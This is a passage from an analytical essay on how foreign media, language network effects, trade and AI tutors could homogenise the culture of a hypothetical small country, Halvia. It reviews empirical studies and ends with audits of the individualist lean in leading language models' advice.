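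This is good evidence against the idea that viewers simply absorb a programme's values, but it doesn't show that the programme had no effect. Viewers can misunderstand where a runaway wife went and still conclude that wives run away more often than they had thought. Researchers who talk to viewers after one episode are also unlikely to detect a change that takes years. To find out whether people change, researchers have to compare those who could watch with those who couldn't.

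### Viewers who copied what they saw

The effects of foreign media are hard to measure because people choose what they watch. If Halvians who watch American serials are more individualistic than their neighbours, the serials may have changed them, or individualists may be more likely to enjoy American serials. Researchers address this by looking for an event that gave some people access to foreign media for reasons unrelated to their opinions.

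Jensen and Oster (2009), in *The Power of TV*, studied the arrival of cable television in rural India by surveying the same people over three years in 180 villages, 21 of which got cable during that time. They could therefore check whether attitudes shifted when cable arrived, and whether they shifted more than in villages where access to cable had not changed. After cable came, women became less likely to say that a husband may beat his wife and less likely to prefer sons to daughters. They also reported more autonomy and had fewer children. Jensen and Oster estimated that these changes closed between 45 and 70 percent of the gap between the countryside and the cities within two years.

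That is a very large effect, but Iversen and Palmer-Jones reanalysed the data in *TV, female empowerment and demographic change in rural India* and concluded that the process was more complicated, because results depended on people's schooling and viewing habits. They found that cable raised women's autonomy specifically in households without a television, which is puzzling if the programmes changed the women directly. Perhaps the women watched at a neighbour's house, and leaving their own home may have mattered as much as what they watched.

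The Indian case is also hard to use as evidence of cultural imperialism, because the most popular cable programmes of those years were Indian serials about well-off urban families. Cable television carried domestic culture to villages it hadn't reached before, and they became more like India's cities. Halvia's state broadcaster could do the same to Halvia's valleys without foreign help. The study shows that television can change how people treat their wives and daughters within a few years, which many sceptics would have denied, but it can't show that foreign television does so.

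Fiji is the usual example of foreign television changing a culture. Fijians traditionally admired large bodies and hearty appetites, and by the mid-1990s doctors had reported only one case of anorexia there. Television, much of it Western, came to the province of Nadroga in 1995. Within a month, researchers gave 63 schoolgirls a standard questionnaire about eating. Three years later they gave it to 65 girls at the same two schools. The share with worrying scores had risen from 12.7 to 29.2 percent. None of the first group reported making themselves vomit to control their weight, but 11.3 percent of the second group did. Binge eating had not increased.

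The researchers interviewed 30 of the girls in 1998, and 83 percent of them said that television had affected how they or their friends felt about their bodies. All but one admired television characters and wanted to be more like them. Forty percent also connected losing weight with getting a job or being more useful at home.

This study gives the most direct account of any of people copying foreigners on a screen, but its design is weak. The 11.3 percent amounts to seven girls. The study made no comparison with a province that still lacked television, and wage work and consumer goods were spreading through Fiji in the same years. The interviews are good evidence that television contributed, but they give little idea of how much.

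In a later study, *Social network media exposure and adolescent eating pathology in Fiji*, Becker (2011) found that adolescents whose friends had more media exposure had 1.6 times the odds of scoring in the top quarter for disordered eating, independently of their own direct exposure. Friends choose each other, so the association may partly reflect similar adolescents becoming friends. But if the result holds, a Halvian family that keeps foreign media out of the house will still meet its effects at school, and this kind of indirect exposure matters for any other channel of influence too.

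### Foreign broadcasts that strengthened local loyalties

East Germany should have been the easiest place for foreign television to win people over. Viewers shared a language and most of their culture with West German broadcasters, lived under a government they had not chosen, and greatly preferred West German programmes to their own. Many scholars, including Joseph Nye, have held that Western media helped bring down communism in Eastern Europe.

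In *Opium for the Masses*, Kern and Hainmueller (2009) tested this with a survey that East Germany's youth research institute had conducted in the winter of 1988–89 and kept secret. The 3,564 respondents, mostly teenagers and young adults, filled in unmarked forms and dropped them into a sealed urn. They rated how strongly they agreed with statements about believing in Marxism-Leninism, feeling attached to East Germany and finding that political power was exercised in ways that matched their views.

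Comparing viewers with non-viewers showed almost no difference in loyalty, but dissatisfied people may have been keener to watch. So Kern and Hainmueller used geography. West German signals reached most of the country but not the Dresden district, which was too far from the transmitters and lay behind hills. In its simplest form, their estimate of the effect is

(average loyalty elsewhere − average loyalty in Dresden) / (share watching elsewhere − share watching in Dresden).

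Among those who answered the question, about 98 percent watched at least occasionally in the other districts and 32 percent in Dresden, a difference of 66 percentage points, or 0.66. If loyalty were 0.10 points higher in those other districts, the formula would divide 0.10 by 0.66 and give an effect of about 0.15 points. It divides by the difference in viewing because the signal can only have affected the people whose viewing it changed.

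After adjusting for age, sex, parents' occupations and other differences, Kern and Hainmueller estimated that West German television raised loyalty to the East German regime by about 0.2 points on a four-point scale, or 11 to 15 percent.

Kern and Hainmueller considered two explanations. The first was that West German news, which covered unemployment, crime and drug abuse, put East Germans off capitalism. Viewers did feel slightly less attached to West Germany, but the difference could have been chance. The second was that good evening entertainment made a dull life easier to put up with. Viewers were much more satisfied with how they could spend their free time, by 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Kern and Hainmueller favor this explanation and conclude that people mainly used West German television as an escape.

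The main worry is that the whole comparison rests on one district, Dresden, where people could have been unhappier for reasons other than television. Kern and Hainmueller checked two dozen features of the districts, from pollution to housing, as well as the votes cast in 1946, and found that Dresden did not stand out. Few people could have moved in order to watch, since the average East German moved to another county once in 64 years. The result is therefore fairly solid within its scope. Kern later worked with Crabtree and Darmofal to look for the opposite effect in the 1989 revolution. Their paper, *How did West German TV affect East German protests*, reports no evidence that the broadcasts played an important part in bringing protesters onto the streets.

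People who stay loyal to their government can still be influenced by a foreign culture. Leonardo Bursztyn and Davide Cantoni studied what East Germans bought after reunification. People from areas that had received Western television didn't spend more overall, but they spent more on the kinds of goods West German channels had advertised most. Regions with reception also voted less for right-wing parties between 1998 and 2013, possibly because viewers had grown used to seeing foreigners on television. Foreign programmes may therefore have made East Germans more content with their government while changing their tastes, and perhaps some of their attitudes, in ways that only became visible when they had a choice.

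In Croatia, foreign radio turned some listeners against the country that broadcast it. Croatia and Serbia fought a war from 1991 to 1995, and Serbian public radio stayed nationalistic for years afterwards. Its broadcasts were meant for Serbs, but they also reached Croats across the border, who could understand them. For *Cross-border media and nationalism* (2011), DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues tested reception in 139 Croatian villages with an ordinary receiver and picked up Serbian public radio in 16 of them. In the 2007 election, reception raised the vote for extreme nationalist parties by 2.6 percentage points, in an area where they averaged 7 percent. Moderate nationalists lost votes. Villages with reception were also more likely to have graffiti insulting Serbs.

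DellaVigna and colleagues tested their result in two ways. One was to look at Hungarian radio, which also crosses the border but which few Croats understand. It had no effect on votes. The other was an experiment at the university in Vukovar, a city that Serbs had occupied during the war. All the students heard the same Croatian news, followed by two songs and another news item from either Croatian radio, an independent Serbian station or Serbian public radio. None of the news mentioned the war, but one of the public station's songs was about a Serbian commander accused of war crimes. Students who heard Serbian public radio became markedly more hostile to Serbs, and those who heard the independent station became somewhat more hostile. Neither group changed its views of Bosnians or Hungarians.

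DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that the radio changed the votes of 3 or 4 percent of the people exposed to it, which is low compared with what researchers have found for media aimed at their own audience. The radio still had a large effect on village vote totals because the extreme parties were small and most people listened.

The backlash in Croatia is weak evidence about foreign media in general, because the listeners had recently been at war with the broadcasters, who were still abusing them. Under the minimal order, the dominant power doesn't invade anyone, and its companies have good reason to be polite to their customers. The ban on force would then remove the best-documented cause of resistance to foreign culture, so Halvians might keep fewer of their own ways than they would if their powerful neighbour were hostile.

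### Liking a country and following it

According to Nye's theory of soft power, people who enjoy a country's culture should think better of the country, and people who think well of it should be readier to support its policies or share its values. The Croatian villagers are evidence against the first step. Those who listened to Serbian radio were more likely to enjoy Serbian music, which is restricted in public places in Croatia, and many probably tuned in for the music. But the broadcasts that came with it helped the anti-Serbian parties.

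Recent polls also suggest that a country's reputation can change separately from its culture. In Pew Research Center surveys of ten rich countries, the share of people with a favourable view of the United States fell from 51 percent in 2024 to 35 percent in 2025, while the share with a favourable view of China rose from 23 to 32 percent. American films and the respondents' own values cannot have changed that much in a year, but the American government had changed. Opinions of a country seem to respond much faster to its government's conduct than to its music. Nye would expect this, since he counts foreign policy among the sources of soft power.

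A country's reputation does affect what other governments do, within limits. *In Search of Soft Power* (2012), by Benjamin Goldsmith and Yusaku Horiuchi, compared surveys from 58 countries with those countries' decisions on matters important to Washington in 2003, the year the United States invaded Iraq. Governments were more cooperative where the public approved of American foreign policy, but only on issues the public was paying attention to. This is evidence of soft power over policy, but it does not show whether anyone became more American.

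The best evidence that a foreign power can change people's political ideals comes from deliberate persuasion. In an experiment in 19 countries, Daniel Mattingly and colleagues showed people real messages from the Chinese and American governments. On average, people who saw the Chinese messages came to prefer China's political and economic model to the American one. But the researchers chose what people watched and questioned them soon afterwards, and few people watch a foreign government's videos outside an experiment. People can also say that China's system delivers growth without wanting to live under it.

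The attraction Nye describes is real and useful to a government, but it is a poor measure of cultural influence. Fijian girls copied television characters without needing any view of American foreign policy. A Halvian may disapprove of the dominant power, vote against every treaty with it and still ask its tutor for advice every evening.

### A medium that answers

An AI tutor differs from these media in ways that mostly weaken the protections they left in place. The simplest of these protections is language. Local musicians have competed best with foreign stars where they sing in a language the stars don't, and a small country's broadcasters have always had the same advantage over imported serials. But the tutor speaks Halvian, and can also write songs in it on request.

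Because the tutor speaks the local language, its origin is also harder to notice. People who watched *Dallas* knew they were looking at Texans, and the Russian immigrants among them were wary. *Foreign Anti-Mainstream Propaganda and Democratic Publics* (Mader, Marinov and Schoen, 2022), a study of Russian government messages to German voters, argues that the effect of such messages depends partly on whether people learn where they come from. The scholarship advice has no foreign character or accent to remind the twelve-year-old that it was made abroad, even if she knows the company's name.

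Being able to converse could make an AI tutor change a culture more than television did, or less. Arab viewers of *Dallas* could go on believing that a runaway wife had gone to her father's house because the programme was over and nobody in the room knew better. A tutor would correct the mistake. But viewers could not ask for a version of *Dallas* that showed more respect for grandmothers, whereas a girl can tell the tutor that in her family the old come first, and it may then give her quite different advice. She has to think of saying so, however, and a child who has learned from the tutor since she was six may have less and less reason to.

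The old evidence helps least with work. East Germans watched Western television in the evening and went back to East German factories in the morning. What they saw could change their work only if they took it in and acted on it, and mostly they didn't. The Halvian civil servant's assistant, by contrast, has already put individual land titles in the draft bill. They will stay there unless he or the councils take them out, even if he doesn't believe in them, admire the country that has them or think about the matter.

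## How trade, work and shared languages draw societies together

The civil servant's son is learning the dominant power's tools and language to get the job he wants in the capital. This is changing how he lives, though his beliefs remain the same. He might prefer the whole office to work in Halvian, but it won't switch for him, and he still needs the job.

The more people use a language, a technical standard or an online platform, the more useful it becomes to each of them. Economists call this a network effect. Network effects can make societies more alike without anyone intending it, even where most people would have preferred that nobody switched.

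### A loss that nobody chose

Suppose Halvian parents can choose a school that teaches in Halvian or one that teaches in the dominant power's language. The Halvian school is worth 4 points to a child, and the foreign-language school is worth 5 because it leads to better jobs. Every child also gains up to 6 points from growing up in a country where people write, argue and joke in Halvian, and this benefit shrinks as families leave the Halvian schools.

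If every family stays, each child has 10 points. The child of the first family to leave gets 11, because one family's departure makes no visible difference to the language. Every other family has the same incentive to leave. Once they have all left, each child has 5 points, and a child whose family went back alone would have 4.

This is a collective-action problem. Nobody fooled or forced the parents, and each made the better choice for her own child, yet all the children end up with half the points they had before. But if the foreign-language school added 7 points instead of 1, every child would finish with 11 and the parents would have nothing to regret. So we can't tell from a mass switch alone whether Halvians are glad of it.

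Sometimes nobody gains by abandoning a local practice until enough others have. A Halvian lawyer has no reason to draft contracts in a foreign format while every client and judge uses the local one, but must switch once most of them have. An agreement to keep the local format would need no enforcement, since nobody would gain by breaking it, whereas the parents' agreement would need a rule or a subsidy to hold.

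### A tipping point between two languages

Abrams and Strogatz (2003), in *Modelling the dynamics of language death*, described the second kind of switch with one equation. Everybody in their imaginary population speaks one of two languages. Let x be the share who speak the dominant power's language, and s its status, a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the social and economic opportunities it brings. Halvian then has the share 1 − x and the status 1 − s. The dominant language's share changes at the rate

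dx/dt = (1 − x)·c·s·x^a − x·c·(1 − s)·(1 − x)^a.

The first term is the flow of people into the dominant language. It is the share who still speak Halvian multiplied by their chance of switching, which rises with the other language's status and number of speakers. The second term is the flow in the opposite direction, and c sets the speed of both. The exponent a determines how much the number of speakers matters. When a is above 1, a small group attracts fewer people than its size would suggest. Abrams and Strogatz fitted the equation to records of declining languages in 42 regions of Peru, Bolivia, Scotland, Wales, Ireland and Alsace-Lorraine, and found that a averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.25.

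The two flows balance when

(x / (1 − x))^(a − 1) = (1 − s) / s.

If the dominant language has a status of 0.6, the right side is 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67. With a at 1.31, x / (1 − x) is 0.67 raised to the power 1 / 0.31, or 0.27, so x is 0.27 / 1.27, or about 21 percent. This balance is unstable. At a share of 15 percent, the dominant language gains speakers at a rate of 0.042c and loses them at 0.048c, so it dies out. At 30 percent, it gains them at 0.087c and loses them at 0.075c, so it spreads until nobody speaks Halvian.

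| Status of the dominant language | Share above which it takes over | Share Halvian needs to survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.55 | 34% | 66% |
| 0.60 | 21% | 79% |
| 0.70 | 6% | 94% |

A modest advantage in status therefore moves the tipping point a long way. At 0.6, Halvian will eventually die out even if three quarters of the population speak it.

The 21 percent figure is very uncertain. If a is one standard deviation higher, at 1.56, the tipping share is 33 percent, and if it is one lower, at 1.06, the share is about a tenth of one percent. The good fit is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Abrams and Strogatz tested the equation only on languages already in decline. They also estimated status from the decline itself, so low status can't independently explain it. The general pattern seems sound, with a language able to look secure for a long time and then lose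 ground quickly.

### Room for bilinguals

The equation leaves out people who speak both languages. Mira, Seoane and Nieto (2010), in *Importance of interlinguistic similarity and stable bilingualism when two languages compete*, added a bilingual group and a quantity k. When someone who speaks only one language is replaced, k is the chance that the replacement is bilingual rather than a speaker of only the other language. They kept a at 1.31 and tried many combinations of k and status. Both languages could survive only alongside a lasting bilingual group, which required k to be above about 0.35. In general, the more unequal the two languages were in status, the higher k had to be.

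Mira and colleagues estimated a status of 0.26 and a k of 0.80 for Galician, which shares north-western Spain with Castilian Spanish. Those values put Galician just inside the zone of eventual extinction, but the decline would be slow, with about half the population still bilingual at the end of this century. They interpret k as the similarity between two languages, which would be bad for Halvian if it has no close relatives. But they admit that k may not match anything linguists mean by similarity, and it presumably also depends on how easily people can learn.

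*Capturing the diversity of multilingual societies* (Louf, Sánchez and Ramasco, 2021) models language loss between generations. Adults in the model don't forget a language, but families lose one when bilingual parents pass on only the other. When two languages had equal status, one died out if learning the other was hard, and both survived if learning was two and a half times as easy. Even a language with lower status (0.43) lasted in a small bilingual community if its members slightly preferred to speak it. A Halvian who works in the dominant language all day but insists on speaking Halvian at dinner may therefore be helping Halvian survive.

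The same researchers simulated a change of policy in Belgium, where Dutch and French speakers live mostly on opposite sides of a language border. They made it steadily easier for each group to learn the other's language, until most people were bilingual, and then made it as hard as before. A language border came back, but in a different place.

In models that place speakers on a map, a small language has another way to survive. *Modeling the life and death of competing languages* (Seoane and Mira, 2017) describes one in which a language overcame a rival of slightly higher status when its speakers lived close together, but died when they were scattered. In such models, mountains and islands could also keep two languages alive by limiting how much people mixed. Those barriers would be of little help to Halvia, since an AI tutor reaches an island as easily as the capital. It is also doubtful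 whether mountains protect real languages.

### What endangers real languages

Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues (2021), in *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity*, compared 6,511 spoken languages, over 90 percent of the world's total, on 51 characteristics of the languages and their surroundings. They allowed for the fact that related and neighbouring languages tend to share a fate. Rough terrain made no difference, and languages on islands were no safer than others. Five things did predict endangerment around the world:

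- The number of people who had learned the language as children mattered most, and languages with few such speakers were in more danger.
- Languages that bordered on many others were safer.
- Languages in areas with more roads were in more danger.
- So were languages in countries where people spent more years at school.
- Having many endangered languages nearby was a bad sign.

The second result is hard to reconcile with Abrams and Strogatz's equation, in which two languages in contact can't both last. Bromham and colleagues suggest that people in regular contact with their neighbours often become multilingual without giving up their own language. Roads may instead do harm by connecting remote places to the towns where the jobs and the government are. National income and life expectancy did not predict endangerment, so roads and schools don't seem to be proxies for wealth. A foreign AI tutor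 is much more like a road and a school than like a neighbour.

These are correlations, and Bromham and colleagues had only national averages for schooling. Their best model accounts for 34 percent of the variation in language endangerment. A national policy of teaching in minority languages was not associated with lower endangerment, perhaps because some governments pass such laws but don't carry them out, or use the minority language only to help students move to the dominant one.

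Bromham and colleagues report estimates that the world is losing between one language a month and one every three months, a much slower rate than the one every ten days that Talhelm cites. They expect the rate to at least triple within 40 years unless communities pass more languages on to children, and they expect more than 1,500 languages to no longer be spoken by the end of the century. This forecast counts only languages that children are already failing to learn, so it does not depend on the effects of AI.

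Halvian has four million speakers and is unlikely to die out. It is more likely to fall out of use in particular activities, first in engineering, then in university teaching, then in the drafting of laws, while families go on speaking it at home.

### School punishments and wages

Nobody may forbid Halvian under the minimal order, so it would help to know how much past language loss came from force. Some schools in nineteenth-century Wales hung a wooden token called the Welsh Not around the neck of a child caught speaking Welsh. Governments in North America and Australia took indigenous children from their parents and put them in institutions that punished them for using their own languages.

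There is no good worldwide estimate of how much coercion contributed to language loss. *Global distribution and drivers of language extinction risk* (2014) observed that few researchers had weighed the causes of language loss against one another. Bromham and colleagues could not estimate the effect of coercion either, because their data describe present conditions, and they name massacres, punishments and the removal of children among the causes that such data miss. The 66 percent of variation they left unexplained cannot all be attributed to coercion, because it also includes the effects of every other local accident. Their finding about schooling is not purely economic, since years at school include years in schools that punished children for speaking their own languages.

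The tipping point suggests that the loss of a language may not divide neatly between coercion and economic pull. Suppose Halvian has a status of 0.4 and is spoken by 90 percent of the population, safely above the 79 percent it needs to survive. A foreign occupier bans it from schools until its share falls to 75 percent, then leaves and lifts the ban. The language keeps shrinking and eventually dies. Counting speakers would attribute 15 percentage points of the loss to coercion and 75 to economic pull, but without the ban there would have been no loss. The Welsh and Irish records that Abrams and Strogatz used come from places with a similar history, so the low status they measured may partly be a lasting effect of force.

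Economic pull alone is sometimes enough to make people give up their language. Most Italian and Polish families who moved to the United States stopped speaking theirs within about three generations, although no law kept them from speaking it at home. But they had chosen to leave their country and lived among English speakers, whereas Halvians live together and run their own schools. The danger to a language like theirs is probably smaller than the immigrants' rate of loss suggests, though nobody can calculate by how much.

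### Trade and the distance between values

Goods may change values in a similar way. *Product-based cultural change* (Maystre, Olivier and colleagues, 2013) presents a model in which people belong to either a global or a local cultural type, and companies design each product for one of them. When two countries open their borders, products for the global type can sell in both, so companies make more of them. Being a local type becomes relatively less rewarding, so parents put less effort into passing on the local culture. Fewer children adopt it, and companies then make even less for them. But parents in a shrinking minority also have more reason to pass on their culture, because they can't rely on their neighbours to do it. If the global type displaces the local one anyway, closing the border again may not restore it.

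Maystre and colleagues looked for signs of this in the World Values Survey. They compared answers from around 1990 with answers from the early 2000s across 31 countries, using the 416 country pairs for which they had data. They measured the cultural distance between two countries as the chance that two random people, one from each, give different answers, averaged over 30 questions. That chance was 53 percent for people from different countries and 48 percent for people from the same country. Over the period, the distance between countries fell by half a percentage point on average, about a quarter of the standard deviation across pairs.

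Pairs of countries whose trade with each other grew more also grew closer culturally, after the researchers accounted for migration, phone calls, internet access and income. They estimate that a doubling of trade relative to the size of the two economies went with a fall of about 0.17 percentage points in cultural distance, which is small even for a decade. The Global Network for Advanced Management (2015), drawing on an interview with Olivier, reports that the effect was stronger in younger people's answers.

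The theory predicts, more specifically, that trade in clothes, films and cars should make values more similar, while trade in raw materials and other standardized goods should not. In the main results, trade in standardized goods was also associated with more similar values, about half as strongly. That association disappeared when the researchers used only the ten questions with the best coverage. If trade in copper is associated with more similar values, then something that accompanies trade, such as a political alliance, probably explains part of the link. This is likely because 20 of the 31 countries are European, and several had just left communism and were opening to Western markets and politics at the same time. A 2009 working-paper version, *Product-Based Cultural Change*, covered 79 countries and tried to separate causation from correlation with an instrumental variable, the method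 Kern and Hainmueller used with the hills around Dresden. The published article reports only the correlations.

The European sample may also explain why this study found convergence while Jackson and Medvedev, who studied 76 countries over a longer period, found values moving apart. Both findings could be right if trade brings partners slightly closer while larger forces move the world's regions apart.

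### AI in a language of four million

The Halvian tutor speaks good Halvian, but AI can easily be worse in a small language than in a large one because there is less text to train on. It may also cost more. Companies commonly charge by the number of small pieces a model divides text into. They choose the pieces to suit the languages they have the most text in, so a common English word may be one piece while a Halvian word is split into several. If a Halvian contract takes three times as many pieces as its English translation, the Halvian lawyer pays three times as much for the same work.

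Chang (2026), in *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering*, expects such gaps to change which language people use, and gives the example of Hakka, a minority language in Taiwan. A company may list a language as supported even though its model spells it inconsistently, misrecognizes speech or mixes in words from the dominant language. After correcting the model a few times, a person who would rather continue in Hakka may switch to the dominant language to finish the task. Chang presents this as a hypothesis, without measurements, but it is plausible. In the language equation, it means that poor AI lowers a language's status.

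Better AI could again raise the share of speakers at which the dominant language takes over. If a machine can interpret at meetings and translate every manual, the civil servant's son no longer needs that language to get his job. If this cuts the language's status from 0.60 to 0.55, the threshold rises from 21 to 34 percent. Chang also sees a drawback, because a fluent assistant can remove dialect words, kinship terms and forms of politeness while keeping the basic meaning. Halvian might survive but lose some of the meanings that only it can express.

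The tools themselves create a weaker network effect than languages do. Learning a language takes years, whereas learning to use a new chatbot takes an afternoon, and American companies' readiness to adopt cheap Chinese models suggests that buyers will switch. Switching becomes harder once an office has connected the tool to its records, trained its staff on it and hired people for their experience with it. If its clients and the ministry have done the same, switching alone may cost the office more than it saves. The Halvian lawyer has the same problem with contract formats, and it can arise even if a rival model is better.

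### America's export packages

A government can also use network effects on purpose. Under an executive order from President Trump, the United States is promoting complete packages of American AI abroad. One of the order's aims, as quoted by *CyberScoop*, is to ensure that "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide". Another aim, according to a U.S. Department of Commerce notice, is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

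The programme began with the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), which invited groups of companies to apply between April and the end of June 2026. The department received 78 applications, according to its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the department chose the first 33 groups in mid-November. Each had to offer a full package, from hardware and data to models, security and applications. American diplomats will present the packages to foreign governments as a "menu", and the sellers get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. A second phase, due to open for applications on 30 November, lets companies seek support for single deals without offering a full package.

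It is not yet clear how many countries will buy from the 33 groups. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in June that the government might approve deals that companies would have made anyway. If so, the programme will have little effect, and the spread of American AI will depend mostly on its price and quality. Financing could matter more where it reaches a country early. Where adoption has a tipping point, a seller has to subsidize only enough customers to pass it, because the rest then have their own reasons to follow.

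Washington also keeps control over part of what it sells. On 15 November the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to stop buyers from getting around export restrictions by using advanced chips remotely through data centres in third countries. The same announcement included a promise to promote American technology worldwide. A real Halvia would have to consider whether such a rule might one day be used against it. The scenario's ban on threats removes this reason to hesitate.

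If the Halvian tax office buys a package, it will probably base its choice on price, security and how well the package handles tax records. It will also get the package's models, along with their default values.

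## The values in leading AI systems, and whether national models differ

The Halvian tax office could instead buy a Chinese package or wait for Halvia to build its own model. Either choice would help preserve Halvian ways only if the new model had different default values. Researchers have tested more than a hundred models from several countries, and changing the supplier seems to change the values less than one might expect.

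### Where default values come from

Most training text is in English, and text in other languages can also reflect an English-speaking outlook. Madva, Srivatsa and colleagues (2026) write in *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation* that most models learn from translations of English material collected mainly in cities, and so handle Indian contexts poorly. A model trained this way could write fluent Hindi but give a poor account of how a Hindi-speaking village divides its land.

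Developers then refine the model using ratings from people, whose judgments reflect their own cultures (*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, 2026). But raters seldom pick an answer for its values. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examined the reasons people gave for preferring one answer to another in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Helpfulness came up in 55.7 percent of the explanations and agreement with values in only 11.4 percent. A model can still pick up values from these choices. If the clearer of two answers also tells a girl to follow her ambitions, a rater who only wanted clarity rewards that advice too.

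Companies also write rules for their models. Anthropic trains its model Claude partly on a document of principles. Jeripity Venkata (2026) suggests in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* that the document's emphasis on personal autonomy helps explain why Claude gives individualist advice. That explanation is doubtful, because OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was not trained on that document and gave equally individualist advice in the same study.

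Governments also set rules. Since August 2023, China has required generative AI services offered to its public to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025, President Trump ordered American federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Both governments were mainly concerned with politics. Their rules do not cover what a model should say to a twelve-year-old about a scholarship and a sick grandmother, so the answer to her still depends mostly on the training text, the raters and the company.

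### How an audit works

To audit a model's values, researchers ask it questions that people in many countries have already answered. They may ask in several languages, or add a sentence such as "I am from India". A model can answer differently each time, so they usually repeat each question. They then measure how far the model's average answer is from each country's.

The first audits made "Western bias" a familiar phrase. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) recounts that in 2022, Johnson and colleagues asked GPT-3 to summarize texts that conflicted with American values and found that American views influenced the summaries. Tao and colleagues reported in 2024 that five GPT models gave survey answers close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. But *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4's answers to one questionnaire matched Chinese values better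 than American or Arab ones. Companies have since replaced all these models, so the findings are mainly of historical interest.

That questionnaire, based on the work of the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, also has a technical flaw. Each score includes a constant that the researcher chooses, and a different constant can move a model's scores closer to one country's and further from another's. Other surveys avoid this flaw but share a second one. A model may answer differently when it has to pick from a list than when it can write freely, and small changes in wording can alter its choice.

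Even people's questionnaire answers are a poor guide to what they would do. Yao and colleagues had more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore fill in a standard values questionnaire and then rank the values that mattered in concrete situations. The questionnaire correctly predicted which of two values a person would put first about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Someone who generally values independence may still defer to their parents about a wedding. A model's questionnaire answers probably predict its advice no better, so a good audit has to include requests for advice.

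### An audit of personal advice

Jeripity Venkata wrote ten dilemmas, including whether to accept an arranged marriage, whether an eldest child may stay abroad and whether to challenge a manager, and put them to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each dilemma ended with "What should I do?" The imagined users came from ten countries and wrote in English or their own language, with or without naming their country. Two other language models scored each of the 840 answers from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist).

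To compare the advice with local opinion, the study matched every dilemma to a question in the World Values Survey and put each country's average answer on the same scale:

survey score = 1 + 4 × (national average − lowest possible answer) / (highest possible answer − lowest possible answer).

The gap is the advice score minus the survey score. When a model scores 3.9 on whether an Indian woman should keep her career after marriage, and India's survey score is 2.08, the gap is +1.82.

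On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey scores. The gap was 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini. The gap was widest on women's careers and arranged marriage, at about 1.8 points each. On challenging a manager, the models advised slightly more deference than the survey scores implied.

| Country | Survey score | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 1.94 | +1.85 |
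| India | 2.08 | +0.82 |
| Germany | 3.38 | +0.68 |
| Japan | 4.07 | −0.43 |

"Western bias" is an awkward description, since the models were almost as far from German opinion as from Indian opinion. Japan was the only country where the advice was more collectivist than the survey score. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to old stereotypes of Japan in the training text. But Japan also had the most individualist survey score of the ten countries, and a model that gave everyone identical advice would tend to be more collectivist than the most individualist country.

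The survey scores themselves may be wrong. The paper lists question 45 of the survey's seventh wave as being about divorce, question 71 about authority, and question 75 about gender roles. In the questionnaire, question 45 is about whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing, question 71 is about confidence in the government, and question 75 is about confidence in universities. Perhaps the paper only mislabels the questions. But if it calculated the scores from those questions, many of the gaps come from comparing advice about marriage and careers with opinions about something else. Japan might then be an exception mainly because unusually few Japanese people want more respect for authority.

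Comparisons among the pieces of advice are more reliable because they don't depend on the survey. Claude and GPT-5.4 were almost equally individualist. When users named their country, writing in their own language instead of English made Claude's advice 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist, with no clear difference for GPT-5.4. A Halvian who writes in Halvian therefore can't count on getting advice that better reflects Halvian values.

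### Why answers in a language don't match the people who speak it

A model's answers can change with the language of the question without following national opinion. Suppose people in three countries rate how justifiable divorce is on a ten-point scale, giving it 2, 5 and 8, and a model answering in their languages gives it 6, 4 and 5. The model's answers vary, but they don't show which country is the most permissive.

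Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, found a similar pattern in GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old OpenAI model. They asked it how justifiable various acts were, from fare-dodging to euthanasia, using the survey's wording in each country's languages. The answers differed a good deal between languages, but they matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. In the model's answers, rich Western countries and the rest of the world were closer together than they are in surveys. Countries within each of those two groups were about as far apart as in surveys, or slightly farther.

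The pattern depended on the subject. In every language, the model condemned bribery and tax cheating almost completely, more strongly than people do. On homosexuality, abortion and divorce, its answers clustered around the values typical of Western countries. The paper is inconsistent about whether these answers were stricter or more permissive than opinion elsewhere, so only the clustering is safe to rely on. On political violence, its answers varied more between countries than people's do, which would not happen if the model were expressing a single Western outlook in every language.

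A newer study of politics, *Clash of Languages* (2026), supports the same conclusion. It measured which position counted as politically neutral in a model's answers in 16 languages, on 14 topics. The neutral position changed with the language, but after correcting for the number of tests, the study found no reliable link on any topic between that position and the values of the countries where people speak the language.

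*LLMs and Cultural Values* tested ten models on 63 survey questions in 11 languages, with and without an instruction to answer from a particular country's perspective. The instruction brought the models' answers closer to that country's than switching languages did. Doing both was no better than giving the instruction in English. Whatever the prompt, the answers still leaned toward the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

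Japan's place in that group is surprising, given the advice study. The two results could both be right if models happen to resemble modern Japanese people by default but resemble them less when told that the user is Japanese. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) provides some support for this. It found that when eight models were told to answer as Japanese people, their answers showed less interest in free time than those of real Japanese respondents.

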